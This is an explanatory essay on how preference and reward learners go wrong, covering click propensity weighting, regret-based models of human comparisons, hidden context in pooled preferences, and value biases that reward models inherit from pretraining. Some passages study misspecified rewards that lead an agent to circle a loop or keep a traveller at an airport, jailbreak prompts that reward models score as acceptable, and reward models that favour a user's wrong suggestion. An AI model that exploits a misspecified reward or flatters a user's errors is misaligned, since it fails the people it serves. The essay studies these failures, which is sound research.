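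Exposure bias arises when some results get more clicks because customers are more likely to look at them. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) corrects it by weighting each click by 1/p, where p, the propensity, is the probability that the customer looked at that result. If customers look at the beach hotel with probability 0.9 and the station hotel with probability 0.3, the beach hotel's 180 clicks count as 180/0.9 = 200, and the station hotel's 60 count as 60/0.3 = 200.

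To see why this works, let r be 1 if a hotel suits a customer and 0 if it does not, and let o be 1 if she looks at it and 0 if she does not. She clicks when o·r is 1. Since o is 1 with probability p, the expected value of her weighted click is

E[o·r/p] = p·r/p = r

The effect of the hotel's position cancels out. The learner does not need to know whether a customer rejected a hotel or never saw it, because a missing click counts as zero in both cases. An older method treated a click on the second result as a preference for it over the first. Preferences recorded this way include only cases where customers disagreed with the order on the page, so learners that used them tended to reverse that order.

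Joachims and colleagues estimate the propensities with a small experiment that moves randomly chosen results to the top and measures how the clicks change. Their method substantially improved the results on a working search engine. The method requires that every item that might suit a customer has some chance of being seen, and that the propensities depend only on things the learner can observe.

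If a site never shows night trains, no weighting can recover people's interest in them. If customers look at a hotel in only 1 percent of searches, it gets about 2 clicks in 1,000 searches, and the learner counts each click as 100. The estimate should be 200, but chance alone typically moves it by about 140. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes this variation as the main weakness of an otherwise unbiased method. More data would reduce it, but engineers usually cap the weights instead, which Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, points out deliberately reintroduces bias. If the learner treats every chance of being looked at below 5 percent as 5 percent, the hotel's estimate settles at 40 instead of 200, however much data arrives.

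Wrong propensities also cause lasting errors. A learner that uses 45 percent as the probability that customers look at the second result gives the station hotel a score of 133 instead of 200, a false gap of 0.4. Position can affect more than attention. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) notes that weighting by exposure does not remove other sources of bias. For example, some customers trust the site and click on the first result whether or not it suits them. If this adds 90 clicks per 1,000 searches, the beach hotel gets 270 clicks and a score of 300. The learner would have to subtract the 90 before dividing by 0.9.

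Oosterhuis shows that such corrections can be unbiased only if the chance of a click at each position is a constant plus a multiple of how well the item suits the customer.

Sites that tailor their pages to each customer create a further problem. Suppose half of the customers are rich. The site shows a luxury hotel to 80 percent of the rich customers and 20 percent of the others, and of those who see it, half of the rich and a tenth of the others book it. If everyone saw the hotel, 30 percent would book it. Out of 1,000 customers, 500 see the hotel and 210 book it. A learner that does not know who is rich divides 210 by 0.5, the share of customers who saw the hotel, and estimates that 420 of the 1,000, or 42 percent, would book. *PUID* (2026) describes hidden influences of this kind, such as a customer's finances or intentions, as widespread in real recommender systems. Some methods deal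 with them by assuming a limit on how strong they can be, and others by using additional data.

If the beach hotel always comes first, a learner cannot estimate both the propensities and the utilities from the same clicks without a separate experiment. Two explanations fit the 180 and 60 clicks equally well: customers look at the first result three times as often, or the beach hotel suits three times as many people. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) recounts a proof that a standard class of click models can separate propensities from utilities only if the site sometimes swaps items at random, with enough different swaps to link all the positions.

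A hotel's clicks also depend on what appears beside it. A mediocre hotel gets many clicks if the site always lists it next to bad ones. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) reports earlier work in which models of choice from a set, such as the logit model, greatly reduced this effect. Unlike a count of clicks, these models take into account which alternatives the customer turned down.

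### Judging unfinished behaviour

People who teach a robot or a game-playing program often watch two short clips of its behaviour and say which is better. Learners usually assume that these judgements depend on the partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip, put through the Bradley–Terry formula. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a clip is heading. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and in the other clip a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The following numbers are our own:

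| | Speeding towards the wall | Escaping with a scrape |
|---|---|---|
| Best total reward possible from the start of the clip | 0 | −5 |
| Reward during the clip | 0 | −5 |
| Best total reward possible from the end of the clip | −100 | 0 |
| Partial return | 0 | −5 |
| Regret | 100 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | −100 | −5 |

Partial return favours the car that is about to crash. Regret, in this setting, is the value lost within a clip through poor decisions:

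regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

Here V is the best total reward possible from a given point. The second driver has no regret, because a scrape was the best result still available. When luck affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues judge each decision by its expected result, so buying a lottery ticket is still a mistake if the ticket happens to win. Bootstrapped return adds the future that a person expects to the rewards in the clip:

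bootstrapped return = rewards in the clip + V̂(end)

where V̂ is the person's own estimate, right or wrong. In the table, we have assumed that it is right.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to work out the best policies, while comparisons based on partial return may not be. Suppose a robot in a maze gets a reward of −1 for each step until it finds the exit. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the partial returns of any two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, so comparisons between them do not change. But the reward for each step is now 1, so the best policy is to stay in the maze forever.

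They also tested the models on people. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared clips from a delivery game in which a vehicle earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Regret predicted their judgements better than partial return did, and a learner that assumed people judged by regret found better policies. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead studies ways to get people to judge clips as the learner assumes they do.

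Most learners still assume partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what such a learner learns from people who judge by regret. The learner infers each action's optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action in a state and, for any other action, minus the value lost by taking it. An agent that treats these advantages as rewards will still take the best action in every state. The advantages are the true rewards after potential shaping, with the state values as the potential, so they are safe to use as rewards in the original environment but may fail in a new one.

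Even in the original environment, small errors in the learned advantages can matter if the agent treats them as rewards. If the learned advantages around a loop add up to 0.1 when the true total is negative, the agent gains 0.1 on every lap and may circle indefinitely instead of finishing its task. Knox and colleagues recommend treating the learned function as an advantage function and taking the action with the highest advantage. An agent that does this does not add up rewards, so it has no incentive to circle.

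The regret model assumes that people know what good behaviour looks like. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example of someone who does not. A woman wants a robot to quickly reach a treasure on its right. She compares two clips, one of the robot moving left and one of it moving right. She prefers the first because she wrongly believes that the robot will leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, next to the treasure. A learner that knows the grid does not wrap around, and assumes she knows it too, will infer that she attaches a large reward to the left edge.

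Marklund and Van Roy's learner assumes bootstrapped return instead and estimates two functions, the teacher's rewards and her expectations. It can tell them apart because two clips that end in the same place have the same expected future, so her preference between them depends only on the rewards. They prove that the learned rewards express her goals even if her beliefs are false, provided she judges clips consistently with how she would rank the complete futures she imagines. The method also recovers the right goals if people really do judge by partial return.

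### Mistaking means for ends

A person who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that a learner can do great harm if it even slightly confuses means with ends. Their example has three states, which we can picture as a traveller's home, an airport and an island she loves. Each day at home, she has a 1/100 chance of being offered a flight. If she takes it, she spends a day at the airport (reward −1), then a day on the island (reward 100), and then goes home, where the reward is 0.

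If she takes every flight, a full cycle lasts 102 days on average and brings a total reward of 99, or 0.97 a day. Being at the airport is therefore worth about 97 more than being at home, because the island is one day away. Being on the island is worth about 99 more than being at home.

Suppose the learned reward for each state is 95 percent true reward and 5 percent value. The airport gets 0.95·(−1) + 0.05·97 = 3.9 and the island gets about 100. Taking every flight then earns a learned reward of (3.9 + 100)/102, or about 1.0 a day, while waiting at the airport earns 3.9 a day. An assistant that maximises the learned reward will keep her at the airport forever, where her true reward is −1 a day, the worst possible result.

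Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed degree of confusion, however small, if the island is good enough and flights are rare enough. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar failures wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some unpleasant state on the way to them is easy to stay in.

A learner could confuse means and ends by mistaking a state's value for its reward. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and judge them by bootstrapped return, while the learner assumes they use partial return. With unlimited data, the reward it learns for each state equals the state's value plus a constant. If the clips are longer, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

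This conclusion is much harsher than that of Knox and colleagues because the numbers learned in their case are advantages rather than state values. An advantage subtracts the value of the state the traveller is already in, so another day at the airport gets no credit for the trip ahead and scores below zero. A learner that uses the airport's value as a reward gives her that credit again every day she stays.

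### Who produced the behaviour

What happens after a clip ends also depends on which policy is acting. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) consider recordings from several policies, some good and some bad, without labels showing which policy produced each recording. In their example with two states, the second state looks better in recordings of a poor policy, with a score of 10, while the first looks better in recordings of the best policy, with a score of 20.

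To complete the example, let the states be the start of a mountain road and the start of a valley road, and suppose that a novice and an expert get these total rewards:

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain road | 0 | 20 |
| Valley road | 10 | 10 |

A learner that treats every recording as the expert's work attributes the mountain road's results, 20 on some days and 0 on others, to chance, such as bad weather. If three quarters of the recordings are the novice's, the mountain road averages 5 and the valley road 10, so the learner chooses the valley, even though an expert would have done better on the mountain. Cho and colleagues call this error likelihood mismatch, and more recordings in the same proportions will not correct it.

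Optimal advantage does not solve the problem, because it is calculated as if the best policy takes over after each action. Its value is 20 − 20 = 0 for the mountain road and 10 − 20 = −10 for the valley road whoever is driving, so it cannot explain why people who watch the novice prefer the valley. Cho and colleagues label each clip with the policy that produced it. They subtract the best possible value from what that policy achieves afterwards, and call the result negative regret, which is a different quantity from the one that Knox and colleagues use. The novice scores 0 − 20 = −20 on the mountain road and 10 − 20 = −10 on the valley road, while the expert scores 0 and −10. The two sets of judgements then no longer conflict, and both are consistent with the mountain road being best for an expert.

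The learner can use these labels without knowing the rewards. Cho and colleagues prove that the value a policy loses compared with the best one can be calculated from how differently the two policies choose actions along the way. Their method makes the actions in preferred clips more likely. It also moves the learned policy towards the policies that produced preferred clips and away from those that produced rejected ones.

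They tested it on six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, using recordings from policies that succeeded 20 and 50 percent of the time. When each clip appeared in only one comparison, the labelled method succeeded in 66 percent of attempts on average, compared with 40 percent for a similar method based on optimal advantage and 58 percent for one that first learned a reward function. The reward-learning method did better than the labelled one on three of the tasks, by about 10 percentage points in opening a door and about 1 point in the other two. The largest difference was in picking an object from a bin, where the success rate was 84 percent with labels and 18 percent with optimal advantage.

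Mixed recordings explain only part of this improvement, since the labelled method also beat optimal advantage on more uniform recordings, by 72 to 51 percent. But labels mattered more for mixed recordings. When the researchers replaced the true labels with the assumption that each clip came from a policy that always takes the recorded actions, performance fell slightly on uniform recordings and a lot on mixed ones. A program made all the comparisons using estimated regret, so the tests do not show that people judge clips by regret.

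Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to language models in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that someone who reads a half-finished solution to a maths problem imagines how it will continue and compares it with what the model could have written instead. Automatic grading also depends on how the solution continues. A common method scores each step by having a model finish the solution many times and counting the correct answers, so a good step gets a low score if that model is weak. The new method accounts for which policy continued the solution, and it improved results on mathematical benchmarks and on data from human judges.

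### Pooling different people

Language model developers train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, on comparisons made by many people. The network usually receives no information about who made each comparison. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the comparisons but that the learner cannot observe.

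Suppose 60 percent of people gain 1 in utility from answer A compared with answer B, and the other 40 percent lose 10. On average, A is worse by 0.4·10 − 0.6·1 = 3.4. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, and the learner infers that A is better by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine this happening to a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users are well off and do not want to read about grants for poor students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which greatly harms the few who need them.

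With more than two answers, the learner ranks them by their average chance of winning against the other answers, called the Borda count after a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning produces this ranking if the data cover all pairs equally. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) explain that this happens because the best-fitting scores reproduce each answer's average win rate, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores from growing too large.

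The Borda count ranks answers in the same order as average utility if individual differences act like random noise that is equally large for every answer. Otherwise the two rankings can differ, and no algorithm can fix this in general. In the example, A wins 60 percent of the time whether the minority loses 10 or 0.1, so the comparisons contain no information about the size of the loss.

Random error in people's choices helps the learner a little. If everyone follows the logit formula with k = 1, the majority picks A only 73 percent of the time and the minority almost never picks it. A then wins 44 percent of the comparisons, and the learner correctly favours B, but by 0.25 instead of the true average difference of 3.4. The learned difference would be almost the same if the minority lost 20 instead of 10. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons from only two types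 of people who follow the formula, any algorithm's estimates can be arbitrarily far from the average utilities.

The ranking also depends on which answers people compared. If everyone is again consistent and we add an answer C that everyone finds slightly worse than B, the majority ranks the answers A, B, C and the minority ranks them B, C, A.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
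|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The learner now ranks B above A, although nobody has changed their mind about either. If everyone shared the same utilities and followed the logit formula, adding C would not have changed the estimated gap between A and B.

Nearly identical answers can have a similar effect. Procaccia and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of reader, who valued food, art and romance differently. A reward model trained on the original comparisons scored descriptions of romance highest. When the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions to the training data, the reward model scored descriptions of art highest. They constructed the data to show the problem and do not claim to know how common it is in practice.

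Their remedy weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-copies then share the weight that a single answer would get. In the Paris test, adding the copies barely changed the scores. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is always robust to near-copies in this way if people follow the logit formula and value similar answers similarly, because people then pick each of two near-copies about half the time. The guarantee does not cover an answer like C, which everybody ranks below B. The method still relies on win rates, so it does not recover average utility.

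A learner can try to detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number, with a wide range where the comparisons conflict. They tested it on a dataset from Anthropic in which some people had picked the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which instruction applied to which comparison. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of these prompts, compared with 4 percent for one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. When the new model ranked answers by the low end of their ranges, the figure fell to 13 percent, and the model recognised helpful answers almost as well as before.

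Recording who made each comparison would let a learner estimate the two groups' utilities separately. Asking people to choose between gambles would also show how strongly each person feels about A. But choices do not put different people's utilities on a common scale, so whoever builds the learner still has to decide how much one person's loss counts against another's gain.

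## When the estimate reflects the learner's own starting point

Two assistants can infer different utilities for the same traveller from the same booking record, and the difference must come from the assistants. A learner's own bias is the part of its estimate that changes when we swap the learner and hold the teacher's data fixed. We can test for this bias by giving the same choices to two learners and comparing their estimates. This swap test doesn't require knowing the teacher's true utilities, so it works on data from real people.

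A swap can change the learner's prior, its behavioural model or, in a neural network, the weights from which training starts. (Learners may also differ in how well they plan with the utilities they have inferred, which causes a separate kind of loss.)

### How a prior fades

Suppose that, before seeing any data, an assistant estimates that a cheap hotel is worth 1 more to a traveller than a luxury hotel, with a variance of 1. In fact the luxury hotel is worth 1 more to her, so the true gap is −1. Each trip gives the assistant one reading of the gap, perhaps from her ratings. The readings are right on average, but each has a variance of 4.

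If the prior and the noise both follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), Bayes' rule gives a weighted average of the prior estimate and the mean reading ȳ. Each weight is the inverse of the variance, so after n readings

estimate = (1·1 + (n/4)·ȳ) / (1 + n/4) = (4 + n·ȳ) / (4 + n)

The prior counts for as much as four readings, because one reading is four times as variable as the prior. The mean reading is −1 on average, so the expected estimate is (4 − n)/(4 + n). The table compares this assistant with a neutral one, whose prior estimate is 0 with the same variance:

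| Readings | Assistant that expects thrift | Neutral assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| 36 | −0.8 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| 396 | −0.98 | −0.99 | 0.01 |

A more confident prior takes more readings to outweigh. With a prior variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the expectation of thrift would have the same weight as 40 readings. After 36 readings, the expected estimate would still be slightly above zero, so the assistant would book the cheap hotel.

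The error from a wrong behavioural model does not fade. Suppose the cheap hotel gives a free drink to guests who rate it, which shifts every reading by 0.5 in its favour, and neither assistant knows. After 36 readings their expected estimates are −0.35 and −0.45, and both eventually settle at −0.5. The gap at 36 readings is 0.1, as before, so the swap test does not detect the shift.

To see the effect of the drink, we can instead compare the first assistant with one that also expects thrift but corrects for the drink. The difference between their estimates grows from 0.25 after 4 readings to 0.45 after 36, and approaches 0.5 with more. The test is therefore worth running on datasets of several sizes. A difference that shrinks as data arrive suggests that the learners have different priors. If it persists or grows, they probably have different behavioural models, or the data are not informative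 about the question.

### Questions the data never reach

The assistant also starts by expecting that an ordinary seat on the night train is worth 1 more to the traveller than a first-class sleeper. No site has ever offered her a sleeper. If the assistant treats this preference as independent of her hotel preference, its estimate will stay at +1 however many hotel readings it collects.

Most learners generalise from one question to another, and how they do so is also part of the prior. Suppose the assistant assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two gaps. Each change in the hotel estimate then moves the sleeper estimate by half as much. After 36 readings the hotel estimate has fallen by 1.8 on average, so the sleeper estimate has fallen by 0.9, to +0.1. With unlimited readings the sleeper estimate reaches 0. An assistant that assumed no correlation would always have the same hotel estimate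 as this one, but their sleeper estimates would end up 1 apart. A swap test limited to hotels would not detect the difference.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a robot with this problem. A person shows it how to carry a coffee cup across a table. She always keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. Perhaps she does not care about the laptop, or perhaps she was concentrating on the cup. Merker and colleagues give each feature of the task its own level of consistency:

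P(path) ∝ exp(β₁·θ₁·φ₁ + β₂·θ₂·φ₂ + …)

Here φ measures a feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop. θ is how much the person cares about that feature, and β is how reliably she attended to it. If β is zero for the laptop, that term vanishes and every value of the laptop's θ fits the demonstrations equally well. Standard methods nevertheless treat inconsistent behaviour as evidence that the person cares little about a feature.

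Merker and colleagues built a robot that looks for features that vary about as much as they would if people were ignoring them. It then states which feature it is uncertain about and requests more demonstrations. In a simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, these targeted requests recovered people's rewards significantly better than random requests or passive observation. The method still depends on a language model's initial estimate of which features people are likely to care about. If the model wrongly rates a feature as irrelevant, the robot is unlikely to ask about it.

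### Values that reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model from a base model, a language model that has learned to predict text by training on a large collection of documents (pretraining). They replace its output with a single score and then adjust its weights to fit human comparisons (fine-tuning). The pretrained weights act as a kind of prior.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models from the public RewardBench ranking. Four were built on Google's Gemma and six on Meta's Llama. The researchers used the models to score one-word answers to 54 questions, half of them versions of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half about the worst thing. The answers came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two kinds of concern, agency (individual goals,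 with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability") and communion (relationships, with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship").

For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words, such as "freedom" and "opportunity", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words, which are about relationships, lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which Christian and colleagues call a medium-sized effect. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those from a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

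The two groups also differed on a second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The results for the negative questions were less clear, and only care showed the expected reversal.

These ten models also differ in size, developer and training data, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of changing the base model. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in the base models, before any reward training. They found it in the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model assign to the words, both in the instruction-tuned versions and in those with only pretraining.

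They also searched the whole vocabulary that the two families share for the words that best distinguish them. The logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities for a word can be read as a reward, because it is the reward that would turn one model into the other through fine-tuning. But this ratio can be huge for words that neither model would ever use. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply it by the average of the two probabilities:

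score = ½(p + q)·(ln q − ln p)

where p is the word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. For example, a word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.22. A word with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a million has a much larger ratio but scores only 0.000007. For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had the highest score of all, and "Love" the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models that they tested, and the difference generally grew with model size.

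To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a small Gemma and a small Llama, using identical comparisons and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models' scores was widest at the start. It then narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based one raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The gap stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed.

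The narrowing stopped after roughly 50,000 comparisons, before the models had finished the first of two passes over the data, whereas in the Gaussian example the prior's influence keeps shrinking with every reading. The difference may arise because few comparisons of chatbot answers have much to do with love or freedom, which would make this question more like the sleeper example than the hotel example.

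Larger datasets helped. Christian and colleagues trained further pairs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another source, and found that it took roughly 100,000 to offset the difference between Gemma and Llama. The source of the comparisons mattered little. There were two exceptions:

- Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma-based ones. Their gap from the other two families did not close even with 100,000 comparisons, and on the dataset of 77,000 it seemed to widen during training.
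- A pair of Gemma- and Llama-based models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still showed a large gap. Their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases. Christian and colleagues say that more targeted experiments would be needed to confirm this.

A developer therefore cannot assume that 100,000 comparisons will be enough. That figure applies to one pair of small base models, one training method and two dimensions of value, and other dimensions may need more data. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly single-word answers and only a few model families. Earlier work found similar patterns in longer answers, but the evidence is preliminary.

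The experiment also cannot show which reward model is closer to human values, only that at least one of them is wrong about the people who made the comparisons. Nobody knows how those people would rank freedom against love, and their true ranking may not lie between the two models' rankings.

### What language models expect of people

Pretraining can also supply a behavioural model, which is a set of assumptions about how people's wants lead to their choices. If a developer asks a language model to infer what a traveller wants from her bookings, the answer depends on these assumptions. Nobody wrote them down, so researchers have to infer them from the language model's predictions.

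In 2024, Liu, Geng and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict people's choices between gambles (*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, 2025). They used 9,831 choice problems from a dataset in which at least 15 people had answered each problem. They defined the rational choice as the gamble that pays the most money on average. People's choices correlated with this rule at 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule but only 0.61 with people's choices. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were closer to the human data than its predictions for people had been.

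People who depart from this rule are not always making a mistake, since someone who maximises expected utility can still be averse to risk. But the predictions about people were wrong whether or not the departures were mistakes, and a learner that also assumed people follow the rule would misread a cautious traveller's bookings.

Stronger models followed the rule more closely when they reasoned step by step. The correlation was 0.57 for the smallest Llama model tested, 0.80 for a larger one and 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o would reveal little, because the two share nearly the same wrong assumption.

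People who check the inferences might not notice the error either. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the models 47 choices between bundles of sweets and asked which choices gave the strongest evidence that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with human observers' ranking from an earlier study, and the human ranking correlated at 0.98 with that of a Bayesian learner that assumes noisily rational choice. People interpret others' choices as more rational than their own choices are, so a language model's inferences can look sensible to them and still be wrong.

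A later study had language models play a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds and everyone guesses at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess about 33. If everyone expects that and guesses 33, the best guess is 22, and players who continued this reasoning indefinitely would all choose 0. Real players stop after a few steps. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models adjusted to their opponents but often lost because they expected them to play more logically than they did, whether the opponents were first-year students or experienced scientists. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, according to the Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality,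 study finds*.

The assumption may persist in newer models. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) concludes that people and language models play standard strategic games differently, and that the differences remain across model generations and prompts. But a model can play one way and predict that people will play another, and the evidence on models' own choices is mixed. Bini, Cong, Huang and Jin (2026) gave language models experiments from cognitive psychology and experimental economics designed to document human biases. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs.

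Language models can also reproduce the direction of a human bias but get its size wrong. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compared simulated participants with real ones in experiments on forecasting and ordering stock. In one experiment, participants forecast the next day's demand from past sales. When demand is stable, they should ignore the latest random change, but on average people adjusted their forecasts by 59 percent of it. All the models overreacted too, but less than people did. A learner that assumed people overreact only as much as the models do would correct for too little of the bias.

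Prompts can sometimes help. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) examined how a complicated conversation before a choice affects people's bias towards the status quo. Models told only to act like humans mostly failed to match the human results. They came closer when the prompt explicitly mentioned cognitive biases, although the paper calls this evidence preliminary. A developer who uses such a prompt has to know in advance which biases to mention.

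Relevant data can also correct the assumption. Liu and colleagues mention that Binz and Schulz fine-tuned a language model on the same dataset of gambles, and that it predicted people's choices about as well as models built for that purpose. The dataset could correct the model because it records how people chose when the odds and payouts were known. A traveller's booking record doesn't include her utilities.

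### Changing only the random seed

Even learners with the same design and the same kind of pretraining can produce different estimates. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the same language model five times, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text the model saw. They then fine-tuned each version five times on the same human preferences, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

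On new examples of the kind that people had compared, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of online posts, the largest models averaged 71.4 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But developers use reward models to search for outputs with high scores, and those outputs may be unlike any that people have compared. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of 16 outputs, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different outputs more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed more often, so differences in pretraining, before any training on human preferences, caused much of the disagreement.

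The seed influenced which summary the reward model selected, even though it has nothing to do with anybody's values. Accuracy on familiar examples did not show how the learners would generalise, as with the two assistants that agreed about hotels but not sleepers.

Averaging several reward models reduces this kind of error. For the largest summarisation models, a larger reward model scored the summaries selected by a single reward model above ordinary ones 85.3 percent of the time. This rose to 87.3 percent with selection by the average of five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and to 90 percent with the average of five that had different pretraining seeds.

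Averaging did not remove the errors that all five models shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to maximise the average score, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50 percent. In the human data, lists appeared in about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers, so people had shown no preference for them. Summaries doubled in length, although people had only slightly preferred longer ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

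### When learners agree

To see why agreement can mislead, split learner i's estimate of a utility gap into three parts:

estimate = true gap + s + eᵢ

Here s is an error that all the learners share, and eᵢ is an error particular to learner i. Subtracting one learner's estimate from another's cancels both the true gap and s, so the swap test measures only the difference between e₁ and e₂. If two assistants expect thrift to the same degree, they will agree exactly after 36 readings, even though both estimates are too high by 0.2 on average.

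Language models from different companies share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guesses. The overlap was greater for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models. When one model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer more than 99 percent of the time, although nobody has publicly stated a connection between them.

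Developers also use language models as judges, which compare two answers in place of a human. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, calculated how much independent information a group of n judges provides when their errors have an average correlation of ρ:

effective number of judges = n / [1 + (n − 1)·ρ]

The errors of ten judges built from open models had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of judges with a correlation of 0.56 would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

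A swap is more informative when the learners are more varied. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their random seed, and adding the second to the group raised the effective number by 0.11. The errors of a strong judge and a weaker open judge had an average correlation of only 0.07, and adding five open judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But a more independent group is not necessarily more accurate. On the same test, a majority vote of the three strong judges was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for the mixed group of eleven.

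Learners can share an error for reasons other than their starting points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across two different kinds of judge, but its data could not distinguish between the possible causes it lists, including similar training, literal readings of the instructions and disagreement among the human raters. The bias can also already be present in the preferences that reward models learn from. In public datasets, people chose the longer of two answers 56 to 63 percent of the time, according to figures in *Patterning in Practice* (2026). Every learner that fits these data well will give some credit to length, so a swap test cannot show whether people like long answers for their own sake.

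In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied five reward models, three of which were trained the same way from different base models. They took questions that the reward model got right and added a wrong answer to each as the user's suggestion. The reward model then favoured the wrong answer 24 percent of the time when its base was a Qwen model, 31 percent when it was a Llama model of the same size, and 43 percent when it was a much smaller Qwen model. A swap test would detect these differences, but it would not show that even the lowest rate is too high, since the correct rate is zero. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer expressed with doubt.

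Fein and colleagues could identify the shared errors because their questions had known answers. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share. But there is no answer key for how much someone values freedom or a quiet hotel.

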